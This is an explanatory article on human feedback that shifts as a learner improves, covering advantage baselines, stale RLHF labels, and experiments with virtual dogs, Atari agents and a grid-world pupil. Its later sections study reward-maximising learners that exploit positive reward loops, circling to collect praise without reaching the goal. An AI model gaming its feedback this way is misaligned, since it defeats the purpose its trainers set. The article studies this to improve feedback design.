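# Human feedback that depends on how well the learner is doing

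## What does it mean for feedback to depend on the learner's progress?

People often train a learner, such as an animal, a robot or a language model, by reacting to what it does. They might praise it, scold it, score it, or choose between two of its attempts. This feedback is *policy-dependent* if the reaction to the same action changes with the learner's usual behaviour. For example, suppose an owner is teaching a dog to roll over. In the first week, the dog lies down and tips onto one hip, and the owner praises it for getting halfway. By the fourth week, the dog has rolled all the way over dozens of times. When it stops at the hip again, the owner says "no" because they now expect more.

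Dog trainers deliberately change what they reward as the dog progresses. The American Kennel Club advises waiting until a dog performs the first step of a trick consistently, then rewarding only the second. Psychologists call this method shaping. B. F. Skinner, who introduced it, first fed a pigeon for turning slightly towards a spot, then withheld food until the bird moved towards it, and kept raising the requirement until its beak touched the spot.

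Researchers who train machines on human judgements have mostly assumed that an action in a given situation has one fixed value, which a person's reaction measures. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, challenged that assumption after an experiment in which people praised or punished the same step by a virtual dog depending on how the dog had behaved before. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of training signals that change over time, cites the 2017 paper for the claim that trainers tend to reward improvement on the learner's current competence. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which concerns agents that learn games from live human scores, starts from a related hypothesis that people reward mere "trying" early on and later expect the agent to pursue the goal.

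Feedback depends on the policy only if a change in the learner would change the label that the same rater gives the same action. Labels can also change for reasons unrelated to the learner, such as when raters get tired or their tastes change.

### The quantities behind a label

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner improves by trial and error, has exact terms for what the dog owner is weighing. A *state* is the situation the learner faces, and an *action* is something it can do there. A *policy*, written π, is the rule the learner uses to pick actions. The rule is usually probabilistic, so π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. In week one, the dog's policy is to lie still about nine times in ten.

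*Reward* is the score of a single step, and *return* is the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates reward with a thermostat whose reward is 1 for each step at which the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its return is the number of steps at which the room is within that range. In long tasks, researchers often use a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, to make later rewards count for less.

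Reward alone is a poor guide to action, because a step that scores nothing may set up one that scores a great deal. Two forecasts deal with this. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the return to expect from that state if the learner carries on with its present policy. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the return to expect if the learner takes action a first and goes back to its policy afterwards. Value is the average of the action values, each weighted by how often the learner picks that action:

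V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), summed over the actions.

The *advantage* is the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An action's advantage is how much better it is than what the learner usually does. Advantages must average to zero under the learner's own policy because they are measured against that policy's average. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this property in a proof about learning from human feedback.

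The *optimal advantage* measures an action against the best possible policy rather than the learner's actual one. It is defined as A∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s), where V∗ and Q∗ are the values under the best possible policy. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, describe it as the amount by which an action lowers the expected return below that of an optimal policy. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. *Regret* is the optimal advantage with the sign reversed.

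### One state, three actions

In a task with a single state, a learner chooses one of three actions and then the episode ends. The worst action is worth 0, the middle one 6 and the best one 10. An early learner picks them with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, so its value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 + 0 × 10 = 0.6. A late learner picks them with probabilities 0, 0.1 and 0.9, so its value is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6.

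| Action | Reward | Advantage, early learner (V = 0.6) | Advantage, late learner (V = 9.6) | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | −0.6 | −9.6 | −10 |
| Middling | 6 | +5.4 | −3.6 | −4 |
| Best | 10 | +9.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

The middling action corresponds to the dog's half-roll. Its reward is always 6, which is 4 less than the best action's, but its advantage falls from +5.4 for the early learner to −3.6 for the late one. The advantage becomes negative when the learner's average reward passes 6.

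MacGlashan and colleagues make the same argument in general form, using three actions of unequal worth and a learner that moves from the worst to the best. They add that feedback equal to the advantage would match what professional animal trainers learn to do. Larger improvements get more praise, and a second-rate action can be praised when it improves on the learner's usual behavior but criticized once the learner usually does better. Praise for a good action also fades as the learner adopts it. Here the feedback for the best action falls from +9.4 to +0.4, and it would reach zero for a learner that never chose anything else, so a perfect learner would get only neutral or negative feedback.

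The example is simple because it ends after one choice, so an action's reward, return and action value are the same number. In a longer task they differ, and the action value, Q, changes with the policy because it includes the rewards from what the learner does next. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that the learner already acts perfectly in every state but the one in question.

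Suppose the middling action is worth 6 to a learner that finishes the job well, but only 2 to a clumsy one. The optimal advantage is still 6 − 10 = −4 for both, because it assumes perfect play from the next step onwards. The clumsy learner's actual shortfall is 2 − 10 = −8, which shrinks to −4 as the learner gets better at finishing. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, reserve the word regret for this actual shortfall. They object that using the optimal advantage instead amounts to assuming an optimal policy produced all the recorded behaviour. A "shortfall from the best" therefore stays fixed as the learner improves only if it refers to the optimal advantage, so readers have to check which quantity a paper uses.

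### Four things a rater might be comparing with

A rater who scores the middling action may compare it with something else, called the *baseline*. Most proposals use one of four baselines.

| What the rater reports | Baseline | Early learner | Late learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | None | 6 | 6 |
| Advantage | The learner's current behaviour | +5.4 | −3.6 |
| Optimal advantage | The best possible behaviour | −4 | −4 |
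| Contrast | A remembered performance | +6, if the last attempt was the worst action | −4, if the last attempt was the best action |

Only the second and the fourth change as the learner improves. Reward and optimal advantage differ by a constant within a state (here 10, the value of the best action), so they rank the three actions the same way and differ only in where zero lies. This matters because zero separates praise from criticism. An owner who reported raw reward would praise the half-roll in both weeks, while one who reported the optimal advantage would correct it in both and never praise anything, since the optimal advantage is never above zero. The owner can praise the half-roll in week one and correct it in week four only if the baseline has changed.

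The two moving baselines are easy to confuse because their values in the table have the same signs (+6 and −4 for one, +5.4 and −3.6 for the other). They give clearly different feedback when the learner's last attempt was untypical. The late learner picks the middling action one time in ten. If it does so twice in a row, a rater who compares the second attempt with the first gives 0, whereas a rater who compares it with the learner's general standard still gives −3.6. Under the fourth baseline, two raters who had watched different attempts by the same learner could also disagree without either making a mistake.

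In practice, the advantage and the contrast are harder to separate than they are in the arithmetic. As MacGlashan and colleagues point out, a trainer who wanted to report the true advantage would have to "peer inside" the learner and read off its policy. Real trainers estimate the policy by watching, so their estimate depends on how many past attempts they remember and how evenly they weigh them. Their feedback is close to the advantage when they weigh many attempts evenly, but it becomes a contrast when one vivid attempt dominates.

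Designers of learning algorithms have had to assume that feedback represents one of these quantities. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods by that assumption. Some designers use human scores directly as reward, for instance +0.5 for approval and −0.5 for disapproval. The designers of TAMER, an influential early method, assume that the trainer has an ideal policy in mind and that each score is roughly the action value under that policy. This value is also fixed, and in the one-step example it is again 6. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues based on their experiment, uses the score as an advantage over the learner's current policy.

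Some researchers who study comparisons instead of scores support the third candidate. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people choosing between two stretches of behaviour prefer the one with less regret.

### From labels to a trained language model

The most familiar products of human feedback are chatbots. They are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert describes it in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect *preference labels*, each recording which of two model outputs a rater preferred, and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores new outputs. Third, the language model produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning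 algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model's starting point. RLHF is now one part of post-training, a longer process that also includes instruction training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Developers can also skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation. This method trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, raising the probability of the chosen output relative to that of the rejected one.

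The three-action example applies almost unchanged to a model that answers prompts. In the standard set-up, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode ends after that answer. Three possible answers to one prompt could have rewards of 0, 6 and 10, and V is the average reward of the answers the model currently gives. Raters' choices are usually modelled with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers the first of two answers as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The rewards of the best and middle answers differ by 4, so a rater prefers the best one with probability of about 0.98.

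If a rater comparing two answers implicitly subtracts the same baseline from both, the baseline cancels. The answers' advantages differ by 9.4 − 5.4 = 4 for the early learner and by 0.4 − (−3.6) = 4 for the late learner, and their rewards also differ by 4. A rater's choice between two answers to the same prompt can therefore stay the same as the rater's standard rises, even though either answer's score out of ten would fall. The baseline may not cancel if the two stretches of behaviour start from different states, or if the rater holds them to different standards.

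Lambert observes that reinforcement learning came out of fields in which a reward is a fixed function of state and action, whereas human preferences drift. How much this mismatch matters depends partly on when developers collect the labels. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes *online* RLHF, which gathers preferences on newly generated outputs during training, from *offline* RLHF, which uses a set gathered beforehand. Online collection lets developers focus on high-quality behaviour, but it costs more, and *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) gives this as a reason for using only offline data.

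The related term "on-policy" means, in reinforcement learning proper, that the latest version of the learner produced the data. Lambert points out that people who work on preference training use it more loosely, for outputs from the model as it was before preference training began. Data that is on-policy in the loose sense can therefore come from a version of the learner that is well out of date.

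Whether a label stays correct as the learner improves depends on the baseline. Suppose a rater scores the middling action when the learner is a beginner, and a developer reuses that score to train the late learner. If the rater was reporting reward, the stored 6 is still correct, as a stored optimal advantage of −4 would be. If the rater was reporting advantage, the stored score is +5.4, but the same rater would now give −3.6. This is a *stale label*, one that was correct for the learner at the time but is not what a rater would give now. An algorithm that treats it as current feedback makes the late learner choose the middling action more often. If the probability of that action rises from 0.1 to 0.2 at the expense of the best one, the learner's value drops from 9.6 to 9.2.

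## Does the same action earn different feedback as the learner improves?

A stored label becomes outdated only if raters' baselines change, and a few experiments have tested whether they do. In the most direct one, the virtual-dog experiment, people tended to praise a step if the dog had been doing badly and to punish the same step if it had been doing passably or well. Viewers of game-playing agents also rated the same performance higher if they had just watched a weak player and lower after a strong one. Most of this evidence comes from paid online workers who spent a short time with a scripted learner.

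### Trainers who go quiet

The earliest sign was a drop in the amount of feedback. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met to chat. Every few minutes, Cobot picked one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users to each other or staying silent. Any user could type a command to reward or punish it. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. Most users soon lost interest, and 218 of the 254 gave feedback twenty times or fewer.

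Cobot's average reward fell even though it was learning what its keenest trainers wanted, whereas designers usually expect average reward to rise when learning succeeds. One of these trainers, User M, gave feedback 594 times and clearly liked "roll calls", a word game in which users take turns to sign up to a statement. The policy learned from M's feedback chose roll calls with probability 0.99. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, preferred remarks about the state of the room, and the policy learned from S chose those with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. Both users still gave feedback less often as the months passed. The total amount of feedback fell even when Isbell and colleagues counted praise and punishment alike.

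They offer two explanations. Regulars in LambdaMOO prized novelty, so a feature that amused them at first could later irritate them. Satisfied users also saw no need to keep rewarding behaviour that was already right. Feedback equal to the advantage would fade in the way the second explanation describes. The first explanation doesn't depend on the learner improving, because users might have tired of Cobot's jokes even if it had never learned anything.

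MacGlashan and colleagues cite the tapering of feedback from Cobot's trainers and in later studies, including Ho (2015), as a hint that feedback depends on the policy, but they note that trainers may also get tired. *Learning Something from Nothing*, a report on three studies of people training virtual agents, cites earlier evidence that users give more neutral feedback over time. That evidence is ambiguous in the same way, because a neutral response late in a session could come from a satisfied trainer or a tired one.

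MacGlashan and colleagues also cite *How humans teach agents*, by Knox, Glass and colleagues, as evidence of tapering, but it supports the claim less clearly than the citation suggests. Students trained an agent to play Tetris by pressing one key for praise and another for criticism after it placed each piece. The researchers' leading hypothesis was that teachers would cut their feedback sharply once the agent played reasonably well. They told 27 students that the agent was learning from them and another 30 that they were critiquing a recording. Both groups gave feedback at similar rates, and the data favoured "no difference" over the alternative by more than four to one. The published analysis compares the two groups but does not test whether feedback fell between the start and the end of a session.

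A second Tetris experiment was a better test of whether trainers gave less feedback over time because they were tired or because they were satisfied with the agent's play. Knox and colleagues programmed some agents to choose worse moves whenever their trainer's feedback became less frequent. If trainers had cut back because they were satisfied rather than tired, the worse moves should have prompted them to give more feedback again. Across all trainers, the agents programmed this way did not receive feedback significantly more or less often than agents that always played what they had learned was best. Among people who had trained their agents successfully, the agents that chose worse moves did receive more feedback, but that comparison involved just 10 trainers against 16, and the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

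Feedback on a second-rate action, such as the half-roll, can more clearly distinguish fatigue from a changing standard. A tired rater with a fixed standard may respond to the action more weakly or less often, but fatigue gives them no reason to start punishing something they used to praise. An experiment therefore needs to check whether feedback on the same action changes from praise to punishment, preferably when all the raters are about equally tired.

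### The virtual dog

MacGlashan and colleagues ran such an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked participants to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Before training, the researchers showed participants examples of all three and told them that previous training had made their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task.

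After every step, participants gave feedback with a slider from −50 to +50. Its labels ranged from praise and treats at one end to scolding and a mild electric shock at the other. The slider started at "Do Nothing", which counted as zero.

Each participant watched the dog make three walks from the same starting square, following a script regardless of their feedback. On the first two walks, the dog's behavior was bad for one group, alright for another and good for the third. On the last walk it was alright for everyone. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the scores the groups gave the first step of that last walk. All three groups were judging the same step after watching two earlier walks, so differences in fatigue should have been small. If people were reporting a fixed value for the step, the groups should have given it about the same score.

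| Dog's first two walks | Mean score for the same step | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (now improving) | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Alright (steady) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good (now getting worse) | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

The last column comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether a group's scores lean to one side of zero. The three groups also differed overall (Kruskal–Wallis, p < 0.01). In pairwise comparisons, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the improving group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 for both, after correcting for multiple comparisons). The steady and worsening groups did not differ significantly, so the lower mean in the steady group may be due to chance.

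This result is hard to explain with a fixed baseline. The examples had shown participants the shortest route, so they could tell that the detour was worse. People who compared the step with the best possible behaviour should have criticised it in every group, and people who reported its reward should at least have given it similar scores across groups. Instead, the dog's earlier behaviour changed the typical response from praise to punishment.

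The experiment gives stronger evidence that the groups differed than that the improving group praised the step. That group's lean towards praise only just passed a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.09. Participants also disagreed a good deal. Half of the improving group gave the step +24 or more, but the group's mean was only +9.8, so the other half must have averaged below zero, which means some people punished a dog that had just improved.

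MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people were in each group. The means, spreads and test statistics are consistent with about twenty per group, but the scores are so skewed that this is only a guess. With groups of that size, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the steady and worsening dogs. So although it gives good evidence that people are more lenient after bad behaviour, it gives little evidence about whether their standard keeps rising as the learner goes from alright to good.

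The descriptions that participants read beforehand are another complication, because someone who has read that a dog is "bad" may go easy on it whatever they then see it do. Their feedback would still depend on a belief about the learner's policy, but that belief would come partly from the researchers, whereas in ordinary training people have to form it by watching.

### Weak players and strong players

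Three years later, *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported a larger set of experiments in which people judged from video alone, without descriptions. The researchers recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six studies, to test for a *contrast effect*, in which a judgement shifts away from whatever the judge has just seen. Other researchers had already reported such effects in speed dating, the marking of student essays and investors' reactions to earnings news.

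Ramesh and colleagues recorded agents at different stages of training as they played the Atari games Pong, Beam Rider and Breakout. Each video showed one complete game. A weak agent scored about 10% of what a state-of-the-art agent could reach, and a strong one scored 100%. The *target* video, the one whose ratings mattered, showed a middling agent that scored 40–60%. Participants rated each game as a whole from 1 ("Terrible") to 5 ("Excellent"), without guidance on what deserved which rating. In most of the studies they could not see the score.

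The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group watched and rated a weak agent and then the target, and another started with a strong agent instead. The control group watched two middling games, and the researchers used its ratings of the first because participants had seen no other game before it. They excluded people who failed questions about the task and the game. The group sizes they report add up to 658 people across the six studies, or 73% of those recruited.

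People saw the differences in skill that the researchers intended. In Pong, for example, the weak agents received an average rating of 1.94, the middling ones 2.63 and the strong ones 4.50. In all three games, people who had first seen a weak agent rated the target higher than the control group did, and people who had first seen a strong one rated it lower.

Ramesh and colleagues report a test statistic, the Mann–Whitney U, that can be used to calculate the size of the effect. If every person in one group is paired with every person in the other, U divided by the number of pairs gives the share of pairs in which one particular group's rating is higher, with ties counting as half. The percentages below are the share of pairs in the order a contrast effect predicts, so 50% would mean no effect.

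| Study | People analysed (weak first / control / strong first) | Weak first: target rated above control | Strong first: target rated below control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 32 / 38 / 34 | 66% | 66% |
| Beam Rider | 41 / 34 / 40 | 67% | 63% |
| Breakout | 31 / 36 / 32 | 69% | 64% |
| Pong, score visible | 41 / 37 / 35 | 73% | 55% |
| Pong, target 60% through training | 38 / 40 / 34 | 63% | 64% |
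| Pong, target 80% through training | 39 / 39 / 37 | 56% at most | 55% at most |

In the three main studies (the first three rows), the effect is moderate and similar in size across games. Ramesh and colleagues report all six of those comparisons as significant, with p-values from below 0.01 to below 0.0001. The smallest p-value, for people who saw a strong Beam Rider agent first, looks too small for a 63% split among 74 people, so the percentages are probably a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the p-values.

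The control group's ratings were of the first video they watched, while the other two groups' were of the second. If people had become stricter or more generous as they went along, both of those groups' ratings would have shifted in the same direction, but they moved in opposite directions.

The fourth study showed participants the same Pong videos with the score on display, to test whether an objective measure of performance would remove the effect. Those who saw the weak agent first still rated the target much higher than the control group did (p < 0.0001). The effect of seeing a strong agent first was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.0687). In a direct comparison of these two groups, people who had seen the weak agent gave the higher rating in 78% of pairs. People therefore still judged the target against the agent they had seen before, although the visible score may have made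 their ratings less harsh after a strong agent.

The original Pong target came from 40% of the way through training, and in the remaining studies the researchers took the target from later. The effect was still there at 60%, but at 80% the overall test found no significant difference among the groups (p = 0.24). The two comparisons with the control group came close to significance (p = 0.054 and p = 0.063), but the percentages in the table are close to 50%.

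Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the effect vanished because viewers could hardly tell the 80% agent from the strong one. That would explain why the strong agent did not lower the 80% agent's ratings, but not why the weak agent failed to raise them, since the gap between a beginner and a nearly finished player should be wider than in any of the other studies. People may already have rated the 80% agent so highly that a five-point scale left little room for higher ratings. Ramesh and colleagues leave open whether the effect was absent or their measure failed to detect it. If it was absent, labels might become more stable near the end of training, but one study of one game is weak evidence for that.

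Despite the paper's title, these ratings cannot show reward turning into punishment. A scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent" has no point that separates the two, so a lower rating may just be weaker praise. The dog experiment had such a point. Viewers of the Atari videos may also have thought that two different agents played the two games, in which case they were comparing players rather than following one learner's progress. Ramesh and colleagues then simulated how ratings like these would affect an agent in training, but all their human data come from the videos.

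### What later studies add

Follow-up experiments with human trainers are scarce. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still relies only on the 2017 paper for this point. This may be partly because researchers in this field often test their methods on simulated people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning algorithms published between 2012 and 2024. The review found that researchers had tested fewer than half of these algorithms on people other than the authors. *Reward Learning*'s own human study had eight participants.

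The closest newer experiment reverses the dog study's design by keeping the learner's history the same and varying the action. Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, asked 243 Mechanical Turk workers to help a pupil find one target among 64 objects. The objects differed in six features, including shape, colour and pattern, each with two forms. The target was worth 100 points and every other object was worth 1. Teachers saw the target next to the pupil's latest choice and could respond only with a rating on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good", which the researchers coded from −2 to +2.

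The pupil was a computer script that made the same first three choices for every teacher. The first object had nothing in common with the target, the second had the right shape, and the third had the right shape and colour. The fourth object always had two correct features and was worth 1 point. A teacher who was reporting points, or closeness to the target, should have given it the same score whichever two features were correct.

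The scores depended on how much the pupil kept of what it had already got right. When it kept the shape, which had been right twice in a row, and added the correct pattern, the average score was −0.27. When it kept only the colour, which had been right once, and added the pattern, the average was −0.93. When it dropped both and found two new correct features, the average was −1.32. Both drops in score were statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.009).

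Like the dog experiment, this one is evidence that people judge an action in light of what the learner has already done. But teachers gave the worst score to the pupil that found two new correct features, even though it had revealed the most new information, so they were not simply rewarding progress. Sarin and Cushman think teachers want to establish common ground first, so they protect what the pupil seems to have grasped before moving on. A simpler explanation is also possible. Shape was always the first feature the pupil got right, and an object with the right shape may just look more like the target than one with the right tone and pattern.

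Progress can also change the kind of feedback people give. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, people taught social norms to a simulated robot both by telling it what to do and by evaluating what it did. Their choice between the two depended on how expert the robot seemed and how its learning was going. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, cite a related study by Chi and Malle, in which teachers responded both to the robot's performance and to the impression they had formed of it over time. If people evaluate at some stages of learning and instruct at others, the scores an algorithm receives over-represent the stages when they evaluate, even if no one's standards change.

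The dog, Atari and object experiments set the baseline with only two walks, one game and three choices, respectively. People who train an agent for weeks might settle on a steadier standard, or they might raise it much further. All three experiments also used Mechanical Turk workers, who had no stake in how well the learner turned out. Dog owners and professional trainers have practice at deciding when to ask for more, and could be more consistent or more deliberately demanding.

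The scripts let researchers show everyone in a group exactly the same behaviour, which makes the comparisons fair. But they also meant that a participant's praise or punishment had no effect on what the learner did next. In real training, a trainer who stops praising the half-roll may see fewer half-rolls, which then changes what the trainer expects. None of these three experiments could capture that loop.

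The researchers also made the differences in skill easy to see, but real learners often improve in small steps. People cannot raise their standards in response to progress they have not noticed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have paid more attention to how agents can learn from feedback than to how users can tell whether their feedback has improved an agent.

Some evidence comes from agents that were actually learning. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen analysed recordings of 50 people who scored agents in real time, for five minutes in a bowling game and ten minutes in each of two searching games. They used an image-recognition model to summarise how each short clip looked, then plotted each person's clips so that similar ones sat close together. Neighbouring clips often had very different scores, especially in the searching games. Ji and Chen take this as support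 for their hypothesis that people expect more as training goes on.

The maps show that people scored similar-looking clips inconsistently, but not why. If standards were rising, the earlier of two similar clips should tend to have the higher score. The maps are not enough to check this, because Ji and Chen coloured the clips by score but did not mark when each one occurred. Lapses of attention, slow reactions, or differences in behaviour that the image model missed could also explain the inconsistency.

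## Is this feedback an advantage, a mark of correctness or a shifted standard?

The virtual-dog experiment shows that people's reactions change with the learner's behaviour, but not what those reactions measure. MacGlashan and colleagues think they measure the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the learner usually does. Mark Ho, a psychologist who worked on that experiment, also led separate studies, which concluded that praise signals that an action was right. A third possibility is that people mark actions right or wrong against a standard they raise as the learner improves.

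These accounts differ most clearly when a learner keeps repeating a suboptimal action and when it has already mastered its task. The advantage is zero in both cases, but people punished the first learner and kept praising the second.

### Praise as a message

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) begins with a mentor who praises a student for writing short, clear sentences. The praise stops when the student graduates, but the student keeps writing that way. Someone who wrote short sentences only to earn praise should drift back to old habits, just as an animal stops visiting a place that no longer has food. The student's persistence makes sense if the praise carried information about good writing, because that information still holds after the praise stops.

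In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) turn this contrast into two models of a learner. In both, the teacher responds to the learner's action at step t with feedback fₜ, a number from −1 to +1.

A *reward-maximising* learner treats feedback as something to collect. It values an action by the feedback it gets now plus the most it can expect to get later:

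Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …], with the maximum taken over policies.

In each state, it then picks the action with the highest Q.

An *action-signalling* learner treats feedback as evidence about the target policy π∗, the behaviour the teacher has in mind. It uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about π∗ from the history h of states, actions and feedback:

P(π∗ | h) ∝ P(π∗) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π∗), with the product taken over all steps so far.

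It then picks the action that π∗ most probably prescribes. In their experiments, Ho and colleagues set the likelihood of feedback f at σ(2f) if the action matches the target and σ(−2f) if it doesn't, where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. Silence therefore leaves the odds that the action was right unchanged, while praise worth +0.5 multiplies them by about 2.7 and a treat worth +1 by about 7.4.

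The two learners behave differently only if the reward-maximiser gives weight to future feedback. When γ is zero, Q is just the feedback for the action itself, so both learners favour whatever the teacher praises. Both models describe learners, not teachers, and the experiments test which learner people's feedback would successfully teach.

### The loop in the garden path

Ho's team used a task in which a virtual dog walks on a three-by-three grid. It starts in the bottom-left corner, and its house is in the top-right. The four tiles at the bottom right are a garden it must avoid, so the correct route is up, up, right, right.

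Suppose the owner gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one. The dog goes up, up and right, which earns +3. It then goes down twice, into the garden, which earns −2. A step left out of the garden earns +1 and returns the dog to where it started, with a total of +2. This is a *positive reward cycle*, a problem that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. A far-sighted reward-maximiser will keep circling and never enter the house. An action-signalling dog can learn the route from the same feedback, because it uses each score only to judge whether that step was right.

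Ho and colleagues prove that a fixed pattern of feedback cannot teach a reward-maximiser the target behaviour if a repeated loop of actions earns more reward than that behaviour. A dog's owner can remove such a loop by praising less along the way or punishing detours more, so people who think of dogs as reward-maximisers should avoid creating one.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 36 of 39 Mechanical Turk workers gave feedback that added up to a positive total over a six-step loop on a grid. They saw every possible step on the grid, each taken by a different dog, and responded on a slider that ran from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, nothing and praise to treats (+1). The average total for the loop was +1.20.

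The 2019 paper reanalyses these results without using the slider's numbers. Participants had also said whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of scolding and praise to nothing. Ho and colleagues used these answers to judge five possible loops, and again found that 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one. Thirty-five of the 39 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing.

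A slider that mixes shocks with praise might have confused people about whether they were rewarding and punishing the dog or talking to it. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 80 new people, giving 40 of them only physical options (shock, tap, rub and biscuit) and the other 40 only verbal ones. In the physical group, 36 people created a loop, as did 35 in the verbal group.

These loops are also evidence against the idea that the feedback is literally the advantage. When an action always leads to the same next state s′, its advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the task's own reward. Without discounting, the values cancel around any loop, leaving only the rewards. Suppose the six tiles on the loop are worth 2, 3, 5, 7, 3 and 2 to a beginner. The advantages are then +1, +2, +2, −4, −1 and 0, which add up to zero, or to less than zero if entering the garden has a cost.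 A total of +1.20 is therefore too high for teachers reporting the advantage, provided they imagined the same sort of beginner each time and cared only about the house and the garden.

Not everyone uses feedback to mark correctness either. When Ho and colleagues grouped participants by feedback pattern, 15 praised right steps and punished wrong ones, as the action-signalling model predicts. Another 16 praised almost any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction. Only five of those 16 had left out the house when they described the task beforehand, so most had understood the goal. The researchers suggest that this group may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and saving the rest for later. If so, they were holding beginners to a lower standard.

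### Praise for a dog that has learned the route

The dogs in those experiments had no history with their trainers. In the next experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog for eight "game days". The dog followed a script. It performed badly for two days, improved over the next three, took the perfect route on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight.

Praise dropped by about 0.03 a day for the correct steps before the house, but it was still about +0.65 on the last day, above the slider's "Good dog!" at +0.5. The loop received an average of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 trainers gave it a positive total.

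Two perfect days may be too few for praise to fade, so Ho and colleagues ran a version with 41 people and seven consecutive perfect days. Praise fell by about 0.05 a day and was still around +0.43 on day twelve, when the dog again walked the loop. By then the loop's average total was only +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55).

Neither account easily explains this pattern. Praise shouldn't fall if people simply mark correct steps as correct, but if they report the advantage, praise should disappear once they realise that the dog always takes the right step. At the same rate of decline, praise would have taken roughly another nine days to reach zero, so it might have disappeared in a longer experiment.

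Slow recognition probably doesn't explain the delay. Trainers rated the dog's ability after each day, and their ratings followed its scripted skill closely, with an average correlation of 0.95 in the first version and 0.93 in the second. But a high correlation only means that ratings rose with skill, so trainers may still have thought the dog could lapse.

The trainers were worse at judging how much the dog had improved since the day before. The 2019 paper gives average correlations of 0.44 and 0.49 for the two versions. Ho and colleagues' 2015 paper reported 0.85 for the first version, apparently from the same 37 people, and the later paper doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure is safer to rely on because the second group of trainers produced a similar one. If people judge a learner's level more accurately than its latest change, they should find it easier to compare the learner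 with its general standard than with its performance yesterday.

### Teaching learners that respond

In the last set of experiments, people trained live algorithms, which, unlike a scripted dog, could take advantage of a badly designed reward. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people each. In one, the dog took a random step a fifth of the time, and in another it always did what it had learned. The third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without treading mud on the carpet.

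Each person trained one of six algorithms for ten game days. Four were reward-maximisers, of which two learned by trial and error and two had a map of the grid and planned ahead. The other two were action-signallers with different initial beliefs about what teachers tend to want. Simulations had shown that all six could learn the task from a teacher who rewarded only arrival at the house by the path and punished detours and backward steps.

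People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were much better at getting the action-signallers to finish the route. The reward-maximisers often collected praise on the path without going into the house. The planners were better than the trial-and-error learners at maximising reward, and people had less success teaching them in all three versions.

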